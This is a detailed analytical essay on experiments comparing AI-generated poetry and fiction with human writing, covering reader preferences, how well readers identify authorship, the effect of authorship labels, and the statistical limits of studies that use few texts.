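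In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the ratings. Among the 230 readers who were told nothing about who wrote the poems, ChatGPT's poems averaged 5.30 for overall quality and the human poems 4.18. Readers who believed they were reading poets rated the same poems 0.81 points higher than readers who believed they were reading AI. Part of that difference may be due to the famous names, since readers expect more from a poem "by Emily Dickinson" than from one by an unknown person.

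The readers who weren't told who wrote the poems still had reason to think about AI. The consent page said the study was about perceptions of authorship. After rating each poem, they had to say whether a person or AI had written it, so from the second poem on they knew the question was coming. They called 61% of the AI poems human, compared with 55% of the human poems.

Porter and Machery suggest that people who rarely read poetry like poems that convey a mood or an image plainly, and mistake the difficulty of other poems for a machine's incoherence. Readers' explanations of their answers support this, as they included some version of "doesn't make sense" more often for human poems than for ChatGPT's. The poem they most often took for AI was Eliot's "The Boston Evening Transcript", a satire on a newspaper's readers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*. One reader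 complained in capital letters that it made no sense and could not have come from someone with feelings.

The ratings fit the explanation too. Chen and colleagues found that readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to call a poem human for each extra point they gave it, whether a person or an AI had written it. ChatGPT's poems scored 1.12 points higher, so if liking were the only cue, readers would have called them human about 13 percentage points more often. The actual gap was about 6 percentage points, which suggests that readers also used some other cue that helped them tell AI poems from human ones.

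But these figures do not show that liking a poem made readers think a person had written it. A reader who suspected AI by the second line may have rated the poem low for that reason, before being asked who wrote it. The effect of the labels shows that beliefs about authorship can change ratings.

### Easy poems against hard ones

Most of the readers knew little about poetry. In the first experiment, 90.4% said they read it a few times a year or less, and two thirds were not at all familiar with the poet they were assigned. Porter and Machery found no measurable advantage for readers with more experience. This is some evidence that inexperience does not explain the result, but only about 157 people in the sample read poetry more than a few times a year, and probably few of them were critics or poets.

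The choice of human poems is a more serious problem. Seven of the ten poets were born before 1900, and four of the five Chaucer poems are in Middle English. Davis suggests that Robert Frost, Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker might have done better with these readers. Leaving out popular poems made readers less likely to recognize the human work, but it also removed the poems they were most likely to enjoy. In Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death*, the poet Jen Benka, a former head of the Academy of American Poets, objects to the idea that human poems are difficult by nature. Many are easy to read, and including those in the comparison would have shown how much of ChatGPT's lead came from being easy to read.

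The second experiment is particularly sensitive to the choice of human poems because it had only five. Replacing one that readers rated 2 with one rated 5 would raise the human average by 0.6 points, more than half of ChatGPT's lead. Recruiting more readers would not reduce this sensitivity.

People preferred easy poems to more admired ones long before ChatGPT. In an experiment he described in 1929, the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen unsigned poems to criticize. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, quite a few students praised "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes, while a sonnet by John Donne was received coldly. Few people would conclude from this that Noyes wrote as well as Donne.

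Porter and Machery's ratings are good evidence that ChatGPT could please people who seldom read poetry, at least when the alternative was a lesser-known poem by Eliot or Chaucer. How people who read those poets would compare them with ChatGPT is much less clear from the ratings. Davis finds ChatGPT's poems staggeringly banal, but accepts that preferring them may be perfectly reasonable. Lasky, who lost to ChatGPT, told The Washington Post that the readers had had a good experience with a poem and that she didn't care who wrote it.

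### Picked poems and random ones

Porter and Machery did not discard ChatGPT's weaker poems. Köbis and Mossink had already used GPT-2 to measure how much difference it makes when people select the best poems. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse and had it write several continuations of each. Some readers saw the continuation that both researchers agreed was best, and others saw one chosen at random. Each reader compared ten pairs of poems, with one human poem and one GPT-2 poem in each pair. One group of 185 readers tried to identify the human poem, with a cash reward for accuracy, and another group of 384 chose the poem they liked more.

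| Average out of ten pairs | GPT-2 poem picked by researchers | GPT-2 poem chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Readers identified the human poem | 5.37 | 6.55 |
| Readers preferred the human poem | 6.23 | 6.69 |

Having people pick the best GPT-2 poems lowered readers' accuracy at telling them from human poems by about 12 percentage points, from well above chance to a level not significantly different from chance. The 95% interval for the picked poems runs from about 50% to 58%, so readers may still have had a slight ability to tell them apart. Selection had a smaller effect on readers' preferences, lowering the human poems' share of wins by about 5 points.

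With the picked poems, readers preferred the human poem 62% of the time but identified it only 54% of the time. They would probably have done better by naming whichever poem they liked more as the human one. In *The Pure Poet*, another experiment with GPT-2, readers were also poor at recognizing GPT-2's continuations but rated them as less well written than the originals. In Porter and Machery's later experiment, readers liked the AI poems more, so the same strategy would have given the wrong answer more often than not.

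### Stanzas and haiku by newer models

A newer model produced a similar result in Czech. For *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, researchers cut poems off at a natural break and asked GPT-4.5 to write the next stanza. They compared its first attempt, unedited, with the poet's own next stanza. The 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, identified a stanza's author correctly 45.8% of the time on average. The more they liked a stanza, the less likely they were to be right. Half of the poems were nonsense verse, some of it made almost entirely of invented words, so a failure to make sense might seem useless as a clue to authorship.

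In *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry*, Oddi, Scardapane and colleagues (2026) tested six models on haiku, a Japanese form with three lines of five, seven and five sound units. The researchers discarded outputs that broke this pattern or lacked a word indicating the season, but did not pick the best of the rest. The human haiku were 12 prizewinners from recent contests. Each of 144 students at Japanese universities read six human haiku and six by a single model, knowing that the set included both.

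| Model | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 50.3% |
| StableLM-7B | 52.4% |
| LLM-JP | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 61.1% |
| LLaMA-2 | 67.0% |

Each figure comes from only 24 students and 288 judgements. For GPT-5, the 95% interval extends at least six points on either side of the figure, so the result does not rule out that students have a modest ability to recognize its haiku.

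The students also rated each haiku for qualities such as fluency, coherence and how much they liked it. Oddi and colleagues found that these ratings predicted whether a student thought a haiku was written by a human or an AI, but not whether the student was right. The ratings distinguished a haiku that a student had called human from one that a student had called AI about 79% of the time. They distinguished a correct answer from a wrong one 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

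One would expect this if readers generally attribute the poems they like to people. The AI and human haiku received similar ratings overall, so liking a haiku did not help readers identify its source. The same habit would have helped readers identify GPT-2's poems, which people liked less than the human ones, but it made Porter and Machery's readers less accurate.

How often the students recognized the human haiku also depended on which model wrote the others they read. They called the same 12 prizewinning haiku human 69% of the time when the others were by LLaMA-2, but only 52% of the time when they were by GPT-5. Different students read the two sets. Readers probably judge a poem partly by comparing it with the others in the set, so a weak model makes both its own poems and the human ones easier to recognize.

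### Readers who know more about poetry

Several tests have used readers with more training, but these were mostly students and graduates, not practising poets or critics. Tohar and colleagues showed humanities students and graduates Hebrew poems by a GPT-4 they had coached, and the readers were right about half the time. The coaching had not taught GPT-4 to use rhyme and metre consistently in Hebrew, and it wrote free verse, so these readers could not have used anything like Davis's rule.

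In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (2026), 16 people with some knowledge of English poetry correctly identified 45% of AI poems and 42.5% of human ones. The paper cites this as evidence that AI has reached "absolute stylistic balance" with human poets, but it included only 80 judgements of human poems. *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026) gave 600 classical Chinese poems each to four people who had studied such poetry for over ten years before university. They too found it extremely hard to tell the human poems from the AI ones.

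These readers know more than Porter and Machery's, but none of the three studies shows how a professional poet would do. The Czech experiment found no effect of literary background, but it included only eight professionals, a category that covered teachers, scholars and editors, and eight is too few to detect anything but a large difference.

A test from before ChatGPT suggests why it would be worth asking such people about quality as well as authorship. The Czech study's review describes a 2018 comparison of human poems with those of Deep-speare, a program built to write verse. Crowd workers identified the source correctly only 53% of the time. An expert evaluator thought the program's poems were better in rhyme and metre, but the human poems were better in emotion and readability.

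## What readers think when told who wrote a story

In a label experiment, researchers change what readers believe about who wrote a text without changing the text itself. The poetry readers liked a poem more when they believed a poet had written it than when they believed AI had. Many experiments with short stories have found the same preference, although their results conflict on whether AI's stories are better or worse than people's.

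*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), tested whether a story's stated author and its real author affect how readers rate it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. ChatGPT based its stories on the three human ones, according to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* in the Beijing newspaper 新京报 (2026). Half the readers were told the truth about whether a person or ChatGPT wrote their story, and the other half were told the opposite. All of them then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was.

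Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human ones, and that believing a person had written a story raised its ratings by about 3%. The table shows the quality ratings this would imply for each combination of actual and believed author if the two effects add up, with the lowest set at 100.

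| | Readers told "AI" | Readers told "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 100 | 103 |
| ChatGPT's stories | 106 | 109 |

The publisher's statement, quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, confirms that ChatGPT's stories got the highest ratings when they were labelled as human. In the table, which compares the same stories under different labels, ChatGPT's stories lead the human-written ones by six points when both carry the same label. The lead falls to three points (106 to 103) when the labels are correct and rises to nine (109 to 100) when they are swapped.

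Since every reader got a label, the 3% difference could come from readers favoring stories labeled "human", marking down stories labeled "AI", or both. Separating these explanations requires a third group of readers who aren't told who wrote the story. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), a study of persuasive writing, argues for the first explanation in its title.

The researchers think ChatGPT's stories did well because they were clearer, stated their themes more openly and left readers less to work out than the human stories did. ChatGPT's success with poetry has a similar explanation. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the study, told reporters that models learn to be a sort of "average, inoffensive and accommodating individual" who can appeal to almost anyone.

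Another 905 adults read stories of both kinds and guessed who had written each. They did no better than chance, with 52% correct in one experiment and 39% in the other. If chance was 50% in both, 39% is too low to be bad luck with hundreds of readers, so something about the stories must have misled them, as happened with the poetry readers.

Readers who said they knew a lot about AI were better at guessing who wrote a story, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction were not. This makes sense if familiarity with ChatGPT's habits helps most, since people don't learn those habits by reading fiction. But readers described their own expertise, so the result is weak evidence about critics or novelists.

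### Why six stories are too few

*Bot or not* used only six stories, three by ChatGPT and three by people. With 1,682 readers, it measured quite precisely how people rate those six, but it gives little evidence about other stories by ChatGPT or by people. The poetry ratings have the same weakness, since they covered only five human poems.

The uncertainty has two parts. Suppose a study compares S stories of each kind and has N readers on each side. Stories of the same kind differ in how much people like them, with a standard deviation of s, and readers of the same story differ from one another with a standard deviation of r. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which is roughly how far off it will typically be by chance, is

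standard error = √(2s²/S + 2r²/N).

Adding readers shrinks only the second part. On a seven-point scale with s = 0.5 and r = 1.1, three stories and 841 readers on each side give a standard error of 0.41 points, and raising the number of readers to a million on each side would still give 0.41. With 100 stories and only 190 readers on each side, the standard error falls to 0.13. An analysis that ignored the differences between stories would give 0.06 for the first study, about a seventh of the real figure.

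Basing ChatGPT's stories on the human ones helps somewhat, because a good plot then benefits both sides, but one version may still happen to be much better told. Even if ChatGPT's version had won in all three pairs, coin tosses would produce the same result one time in eight.

Some studies use very few stories. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) had 20 people compare two stories by ChatGPT-4o with one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. One story is very little evidence of how readers rate Moravia's work.

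This problem affects the label effect in *Bot or not* much less, because the same six stories appeared under both labels and a dull story lowered both averages. The 3% for the label is therefore more trustworthy than the 6% for ChatGPT, although it is smaller. The label effect could still vary from story to story, and six stories can't show by how much.

### Two hundred stories

Appel, Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *I, ChatGPT*, used far more stories. They gave 100 German students 50 minutes each to write an entertaining story of at most 400 words on an assigned subject, such as a creative saleswoman. The students worked in a lab on computers without internet access. ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrote a story for each of the same 100 subjects. Then 380 other people each read and rated one story, chosen at random from the 200. The researchers didn't mention AI to these readers until they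 had finished rating.

Readers rated the students' stories slightly more absorbing than ChatGPT's, at 4.90 out of 7 against 4.65. The gap was 0.21 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.41. It was only just significant (p = 0.042), and would not be after a standard correction for testing four measures. Ratings for novelty, enjoyment and how much the story made people think were almost identical. So GPT-3.5 may have been a little worse than these students at writing absorbing stories, or no worse.

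Appel and colleagues attribute most of the gap to personal pronouns. "I", "me" and similar words made up 2.8% of the students' words but only 0.2% of ChatGPT's, presumably because students chose first-person narrators far more often. A prompt asking for a first-person narrator might have removed much of the difference. The students also wrote more, averaging 406 words to ChatGPT's 318. The researchers found no significant effect of length, but their estimate is so imprecise that length could account for the whole gap.

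Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu (2024) showed people a human version and a ChatGPT version of the same stories, sometimes with the labels swapped (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024). Readers found ChatGPT's versions about as persuasive as the human ones but less absorbing.

This contradicts *Bot or not*, in which ChatGPT's stories were more absorbing than the human ones. Both studies had plenty of readers, but Chu and Liu's *Down To Earth* used just three ChatGPT narratives, which over 2,000 people read. With about three stories of each kind per study, opposite results are not surprising. The conflict could also come from different versions of ChatGPT or from stronger human writers in one study.

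### How much a label changes

These studies agree on the effect of labels. Chu and Liu's readers rated a story lower when they thought AI had written it, whether or not it had.

The label on a story can affect readers more than who actually wrote it. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) gave readers identical stories with different labels. Appel and colleagues report that the AI label made stories less absorbing by 0.45 standard deviations in one comparison and 0.44 in another, about twice the gap between the students' stories and GPT-3.5's. The effect was smaller for science fiction, perhaps because readers find it a more natural subject for a machine.

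The largest set of experiments on authorship labels comes from a group that includes Justin Berg of the University of Michigan. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who read poems and stories by ChatGPT. Readers enjoyed the same text less when they believed AI was involved, mainly because it seemed less authentic. The researchers tried to reduce this effect by changing a story's point of view, making the AI seem more human and describing the work as a collaboration with a person. "We threw everything at it," Berg says in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, but nothing reliably worked.

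Readers aren't obviously wrong to value a story less when told a machine wrote it. People value a letter from a friend partly because the friend wrote it, and a reader may reasonably feel the same about a story of grief, though Il Foglio calls the idea that a story gains value from the life behind it an "aesthetic prejudice". The label becomes a problem when a researcher asks readers about the words and their answers are partly about the author. A reader who thinks a story less authentic because a machine wrote it may be using the word correctly, but it is harder to defend finding the same description of a room less atmospheric for that reason.

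### Ratings and money

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) tested whether readers who rate a story lower are also less willing to pay for it. They had GPT-4 imitate the American short-story writer Jason Brown, and it produced a story about a professor troubled by the rise of AI. All 654 readers saw a short biography of Brown and were told that the story was representative of his work. Half were then told that ChatGPT had written it, and the rest were left to assume that Brown had.

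The researchers stopped the story halfway and asked readers what they would give to finish it. Readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus, or up to six minutes of typing out text. The computer then drew an amount at random. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave the drawn amount and read the ending. Anyone who had offered less gave nothing and didn't read it. Because the offer affected only whether readers got the ending, and not how much they gave for it, they had nothing to gain by offering more or less than it was worth to them.

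The AI label lowered the story's overall quality score by 0.28 standard deviations, with the biggest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. The offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and readers in the AI group spent about 2% less time on the story. None of these last three differences was significant.

Abel and Johnson also asked readers whether a different author would have changed their offer. 36.6% said they would have paid more for human writing, and 1.5% said they would have paid more for AI writing. Among those who preferred human writing, 81% thought it more meaningful and 64% were concerned about writers' livelihoods. The AI label lowered these readers' ratings by half a standard deviation, but they offered as much for the ending as other readers did. Among readers who said they valued human and AI writing equally, the label made no significant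 difference to ratings or offers.

The result on money is consistent with the drop in ratings. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more. If the ratings drive the offers, a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should lower offers by about 1.3 cents. The published p-value for the money offers implies a margin of error of roughly two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of that size. It does rule out a large drop, such as readers offering half as much for a story by ChatGPT.

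The effect may also be weaker here than it would be in a bookshop. Readers had already read half the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever had written it. The most they could save was 50 cents, and nobody would see what they chose. Abel and Johnson point out that people might pay more for human writing in public to show what they value. But the ratings may exaggerate the dislike of AI, because the AI group had just read about an acclaimed author and then learned it was getting an imitation.

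The label also changed what readers expected to happen next. Those who thought ChatGPT had written the story were 8.5 percentage points more likely to predict that the professor would use AI for his own writing, although everyone read the same text.

### GPT-4 against Queneau, with the names swapped

In the story experiments above, each reader rated a story with one label on it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, had people choose between two texts shown side by side. In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, including as a sonnet and in Cockney. The study used 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation. The researchers gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a short instruction for each style, and used its answers without choosing among them.

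Each of 556 people saw five pairs of texts and picked the text in each pair that better matched the named style. A third of them saw no labels, a third saw true labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen language models did the same task.

| Share choosing GPT-4's text | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

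Without labels, people chose GPT-4's text significantly more often than Queneau's. When the texts were correctly labeled, the two tied. A researcher who ran only one version would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one it was.

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the gap between swapped and true labels. It was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models, about two and a half times as large. In a second study, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the bias was 25.8 points. The models also had to explain their choices, and they would praise a feature under one label and criticize it under the other. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this bias from human writing during training.

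These results don't show that GPT-4 wrote better than Queneau. The judges chose which text matched a style, and a text can be clearly Cockney without being funny. GPT-4's instructions described the style, while Queneau was free to interpret his own titles as oddly as he liked, and his odd interpretations are part of the book's pleasure. The judges also read Queneau in Wright's English translation. But the experiment was designed to test the effect of the labels, and its 30 pairs of texts make it a broader test than one with three stories.

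The human label read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so Queneau's fame may explain part of the bias, as in the poetry study.

### Admirers and sceptics

Knowing who wrote a story can bias a reader for or against it. Most participants in these experiments seem to expect less of a machine, and they rate its stories lower. Someone who expects a lot of the machine, as Bubeck did after months with GPT-4, may rate them higher. Label experiments with the general public can't measure this second effect because very few participants admire AI writing, as Abel and Johnson's 1.5% suggests. Employees of an AI company might well show the opposite bias to novelists, and averaging the two groups' ratings would not necessarily give an accurate result.

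Blinding keeps both readers who favour human writing and readers who favour AI writing from knowing which text is which. It also hides famous authors' names, but readers can still guess who wrote a text.

How much this matters depends on how well they guess. Suppose readers who suspect AI mark a story down as much as readers who have been told. If they identify the source correctly with accuracy p, averaged over human and AI texts, then the bias left in a blind comparison is

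remaining bias = (2p − 1) × label effect.

When readers guess who wrote a text with 50% accuracy, the label effect cancels out, because they suspect human texts of being AI as often as they suspect AI texts. At 75% accuracy, half of the effect remains. Below 50%, the bias helps the AI, because readers suspect human texts more often. In the poetry study, readers called AI poems human 6 percentage points more often than human poems. Multiplied by a label effect of 0.81 points, this would give ChatGPT an undeserved 0.05 points, a small part of its 1.12-point lead.

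How well people can tell human from AI writing varies a lot between kinds of text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people who judged short justifications for moral and other choices identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. If readers in a blind test were right nearly 75% of the time, hiding the source would remove only about half of the bias that comes from knowing it.

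After readers had rated a story, Appel and colleagues asked them how far they agreed that a computer program had written it. Readers who suspected AI more had found the story less absorbing and less enjoyable, even though nobody had mentioned AI while they were reading. As with the poems, it is unclear which caused which. But even if suspicion caused the whole correlation, it would explain only about 0.04 points of the 0.25-point gap in absorption between ChatGPT's stories and the students', because ChatGPT's stories drew only 0.29 points more suspicion on a seven-point scale.

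Readers who aren't told who wrote a story may get better at guessing as they get used to AI writing, so a panel that was effectively blind in 2023 may no longer be. In Appel and colleagues' study, readers who had used chatbots a lot suspected AI authorship more in ChatGPT's stories than in the students', while those who had hardly used them saw no difference. The two groups did not differ significantly, but the pattern fits what Sears and Weisberg found about knowledge of AI.

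Researchers can reduce this bias by not mentioning AI in the advertisement or the questions until the ratings are in, as Appel and colleagues did. They can also label every text, half of them falsely, and average the results. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, people's writing averaged 54.7% across the true and swapped labels, almost the same as the 55.3% it got without labels. Labelling works this way only if readers believe the labels, and someone who knows ChatGPT's style well may not believe that a person wrote its story.

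## Trained writers against models trained on one author's books

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), expert readers strongly preferred trained writers' imitations of an author to those of prompted models. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on the author's books, the same experts narrowly preferred its imitations to the writers'. Both comparisons used many of the same human texts, so different judges or weaker human writing can't explain the change.

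### Fifty authors and two ways to imitate them

The human imitators were 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of American MFA programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They imitated 50 admired authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney, with three writers assigned to each. For each imitation, the writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage. The writer then had to turn the summary into a passage of up to 450 words that sounded like the author. Writers earned $75 per imitation and had no deadline.

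GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions and the same 20 excerpts. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors:

1. They bought the author's books and cut them into pieces of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happens in each piece.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to turn each description back into the author's own words.
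4. They gave that copy a description of a passage they had kept out of the training, and it wrote its own version.

According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, whose companion study has the same design, fine-tuning used 583 times as much text as prompting on average.

The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though none of them judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees from Britain and the United States. Nobody told either group who or what had written an excerpt. To judge quality, readers chose the better written of two excerpts, one human and one AI. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it. Three expert readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question.

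### Reading the odds ratios

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which look more lopsided than the readers' choices were. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If readers choose the AI text in 74% of pairs, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85. The human text wins the other 26%, so its odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The study divides the AI text's odds by the human text's, which gives about 8. Every choice for one text is also a choice against the other, so the preference counts twice:

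odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Here p is the share of choices that went to the AI text. It equals r/(1 + r), where r is the square root of the odds ratio. For an odds ratio of 8.16, r is 2.86 and p is 2.86/3.86, or 74%. Readers therefore chose the AI text 2.86 times as often as the human text, not 8.16 times as often, which would make p 89%.

The study's predicted probabilities confirm this. For the fine-tuned model they are 0.741, 0.578, 0.803 and 0.699, exactly what the square roots of the four ratios give. For prompting, each ratio averages three models, so the square root gives only an approximation, accurate to within one percentage point. In the table, a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human texts.

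| Comparison | Readers | Odds ratio | Choices for the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | Expert | 0.13 | 27% |
| Prompted models, quality | General | 1.82 | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | Expert | 0.16 | 29% |
| Prompted models, style | General | 1.06 | 51% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality | Expert | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality | General | 5.42 | 70% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, style | Expert | 8.16 | 74% |
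| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, style | General | 16.65 | 80% |

The prompted figures combine models that performed very differently. Expert readers chose Claude's text for quality 43% of the time (95% interval 33% to 54%), so Claude may have been nearly as good as the human writers. They chose GPT-4o's and Gemini's text only 19% of the time each.

Comparing prompted GPT-4o with fine-tuned GPT-4o shows the effect of fine-tuning most clearly. The model's share of the experts' quality choices rose from 19% to 58%, and its share of the general readers' rose from 62% to 70%. The prompted figures cover all 50 authors and the fine-tuned figures only 30, so the choice of authors could explain part of the change. It can't explain much of it, because fine-tuning also helped when the researchers compared results author by author. For the median author, the AI's share among both groups of readers combined rose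 by 34 percentage points for style and 13 for quality.

### How firm is the experts' preference?

The companion study's headline figure is that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases under prompting, while the table implies 73%. The headline figure is higher because it counts majority votes, which make a preference look stronger. If three readers each choose the human text 73% of the time, independently of one another, it wins the majority 82% of the time.

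After fine-tuning, a majority of the experts preferred the AI text for quality in 56 of 90 pairs (62.2%). If the 90 results were independent, the 95% interval would be 52% to 72%. But the fine-tuned models wrote only 30 excerpts, one per author, and each was compared with three human excerpts. If a good AI excerpt tends to win all three comparisons, the study has closer to 30 independent results than 90, and the interval widens to between 45% and 80%. The experts probably preferred the fine-tuned models' writing, but a tie is possible.

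Chakrabarty and colleagues give a narrower interval for the experts' individual choices, from 52% to 64%. Their calculation accounts for the habits of particular readers, such as a liking for long sentences, but not for the small number of AI texts. More readers can't make up for too few texts, as was also true of the six stories in *Bot or not*.

The other results for fine-tuning are much firmer. On style, most experts chose the AI text in 73 of 90 pairs (81%), and even if the pairs count as only 30 results, the interval runs from about 67% to 95%. On quality, the AI's share of all readers' choices averaged 68% across the 30 authors, with an interval from 64% to 73% if each author counts as a single result. General readers made seven eighths of those choices, so the average mostly reflects their preferences.

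The results for individual authors are weak evidence of how hard each one is to imitate, because each model wrote only one excerpt for the test. Readers chose the AI's imitation of Roxane Gay for style 99% of the time, but its imitation of Tony Tulathimutte only 18% of the time. Tulathimutte's voice may be unusually hard to imitate, as the researchers suggest, or the model may just have written a bad excerpt. The researchers also found no link between how much an author had published and how well the fine-tuned model did, but that finding is weak for the same reason.

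### What experts and general readers wanted

The smaller companion study suggested that fine-tuning had led the two groups of readers to agree. It used the same number of expert readers but only 131 general readers, with five judging each pair.

| Majority chose the AI text | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted models, style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
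| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

In the smaller study, neither gap between experts and general readers was statistically significant after fine-tuning. With 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that both gaps were significant, though the gap for quality was much clearer, with general readers choosing the AI text 70% of the time and experts 58%. Fine-tuning had narrowed the gap without closing it, and the smaller study had too little data to detect the rest.

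Experts agreed with one another much more than general readers did. Their kappa was between 0.41 and 0.67, depending on the comparison, while the general readers' was between 0.08 and 0.26. Some general readers may have been guessing. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but two excerpts can total 900 words, which most people need several minutes to read. But guessing can't explain why general readers liked the AI texts more, because random answers move the results towards 50%.

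Readers also had to explain their choices. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers usually preferred whichever text flowed better or was easier to follow. They also praised texts as moving or beautiful, but seldom said why. Experts wrote longer explanations, 126 words on average against 79, and paid more attention to the narrator's point of view, the imagery and whether the tone suited the character. One general reader, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, complained that the sentences were "so unbearably long". Wallace was famous for very long sentences, so a good imitation would need them.

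Experts and general readers could therefore disagree about the same sentence without either misreading it. In one pair of excerpts based on Tulathimutte's work, an expert liked the strange, internet-soaked voice of one, while a general reader found that excerpt hard to grasp and preferred the plainer one. The instructions to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness may have encouraged the general readers' approach.

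### Clichés and what else fine-tuning changed

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removes habits that expert readers recognize and dislike, especially clichés. In Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz, for example, a man who has betrayed his fiancée clings to shared memories "like a life raft in a sea of your own making". Díaz's original is a funny, foul-mouthed account of being caught with fifty women. All three experts thought the human imitation was closer to Díaz than Gemini's.

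To measure clichés, the researchers had a model list possible ones in each excerpt, and two researchers separately checked the list. They counted only the phrases that both checkers accepted, then calculated what share of the excerpt's words those phrases made up. Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text, flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Texts with more clichés tended to get higher Pangram scores (a correlation of 0.60).

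The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things a third explains. With prompted texts, experts were less likely to choose an excerpt with a high detector score, and clichés accounted for 16.4% of that link. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3%. Three measured features of style, including clichés, together accounted for 25.4% of the link for prompted texts, leaving about three quarters unexplained.

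Even the 16.4% is weak evidence that clichés caused the experts' dislike. The detector gave nearly all human texts a score close to 0 and nearly all prompted AI texts a score close to 1. A high score therefore indicates little more than that a model wrote the text, and the link between scores and choices mostly reflects the experts' preference for the human texts. Any other trait that went along with clichés, such as a lack of subtext, could produce the same figures.

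The fine-tuned texts can't settle the question, because only one of the 30 excerpts (3%) was flagged. The researchers estimate that experts would choose a fine-tuned text with a detector score of 0.9 about 68% of the time, but the interval runs from 37% to 89%. A direct test would be to remove only the clichés from prompted excerpts and check whether experts liked them better.

The experts' comments suggest that fine-tuning also added qualities that an editor could not produce just by deleting clichés. The fine-tuned imitation of Díaz mixes Spanish slang with jokes in brackets, and all three experts thought it closer to the original than the human imitation. In a passage based on George Saunders, a man in a parked car plans to murder a politician. The fine-tuned model has him eat biscuits and listen to traffic reports while he justifies the murder to God. One expert thought these details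 revealed the man's age and his divided conscience, whereas the human version "reads as a political manifesto". All three experts preferred the AI's version for quality.

The correlation between experts' judgements of style and quality also fell, from 0.64 with prompting to 0.39 after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that a recognizable AI style had been lowering both judgements. But the correlation could also have fallen simply because style no longer helps readers choose the better text once nearly every AI text sounds like the author.

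### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the test, one of the researchers interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interviews, Chakrabarty and Dhillon sent each writer 15 pairs of texts in which the AI's text had won. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's text to the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had unknowingly chosen an AI text over another person's. Because the writers saw only pairs that the AI had won, they were likely to react strongly. The interviews therefore show how it felt to lose to a model but can't be used to estimate how often writers lost.

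Many of the writers were shaken. One called the discovery "deeply distressing", and another began to wonder what in their own work a machine couldn't mimic. A third, who regularly edited school essays and was used to spotting AI in them, said the model wrote competently, at least line by line, was sometimes funny, and understood irony.

Other comments raise doubts about the test itself. One writer admitted looking mainly for "readability" and worried about having picked the easier text over the more original one. If other experts did the same, their quality choices may partly reflect how easy a short excerpt is to read the first time. Another writer saw the imitations as paid work to fit into limited time, so the human texts may not be the best these writers could do.

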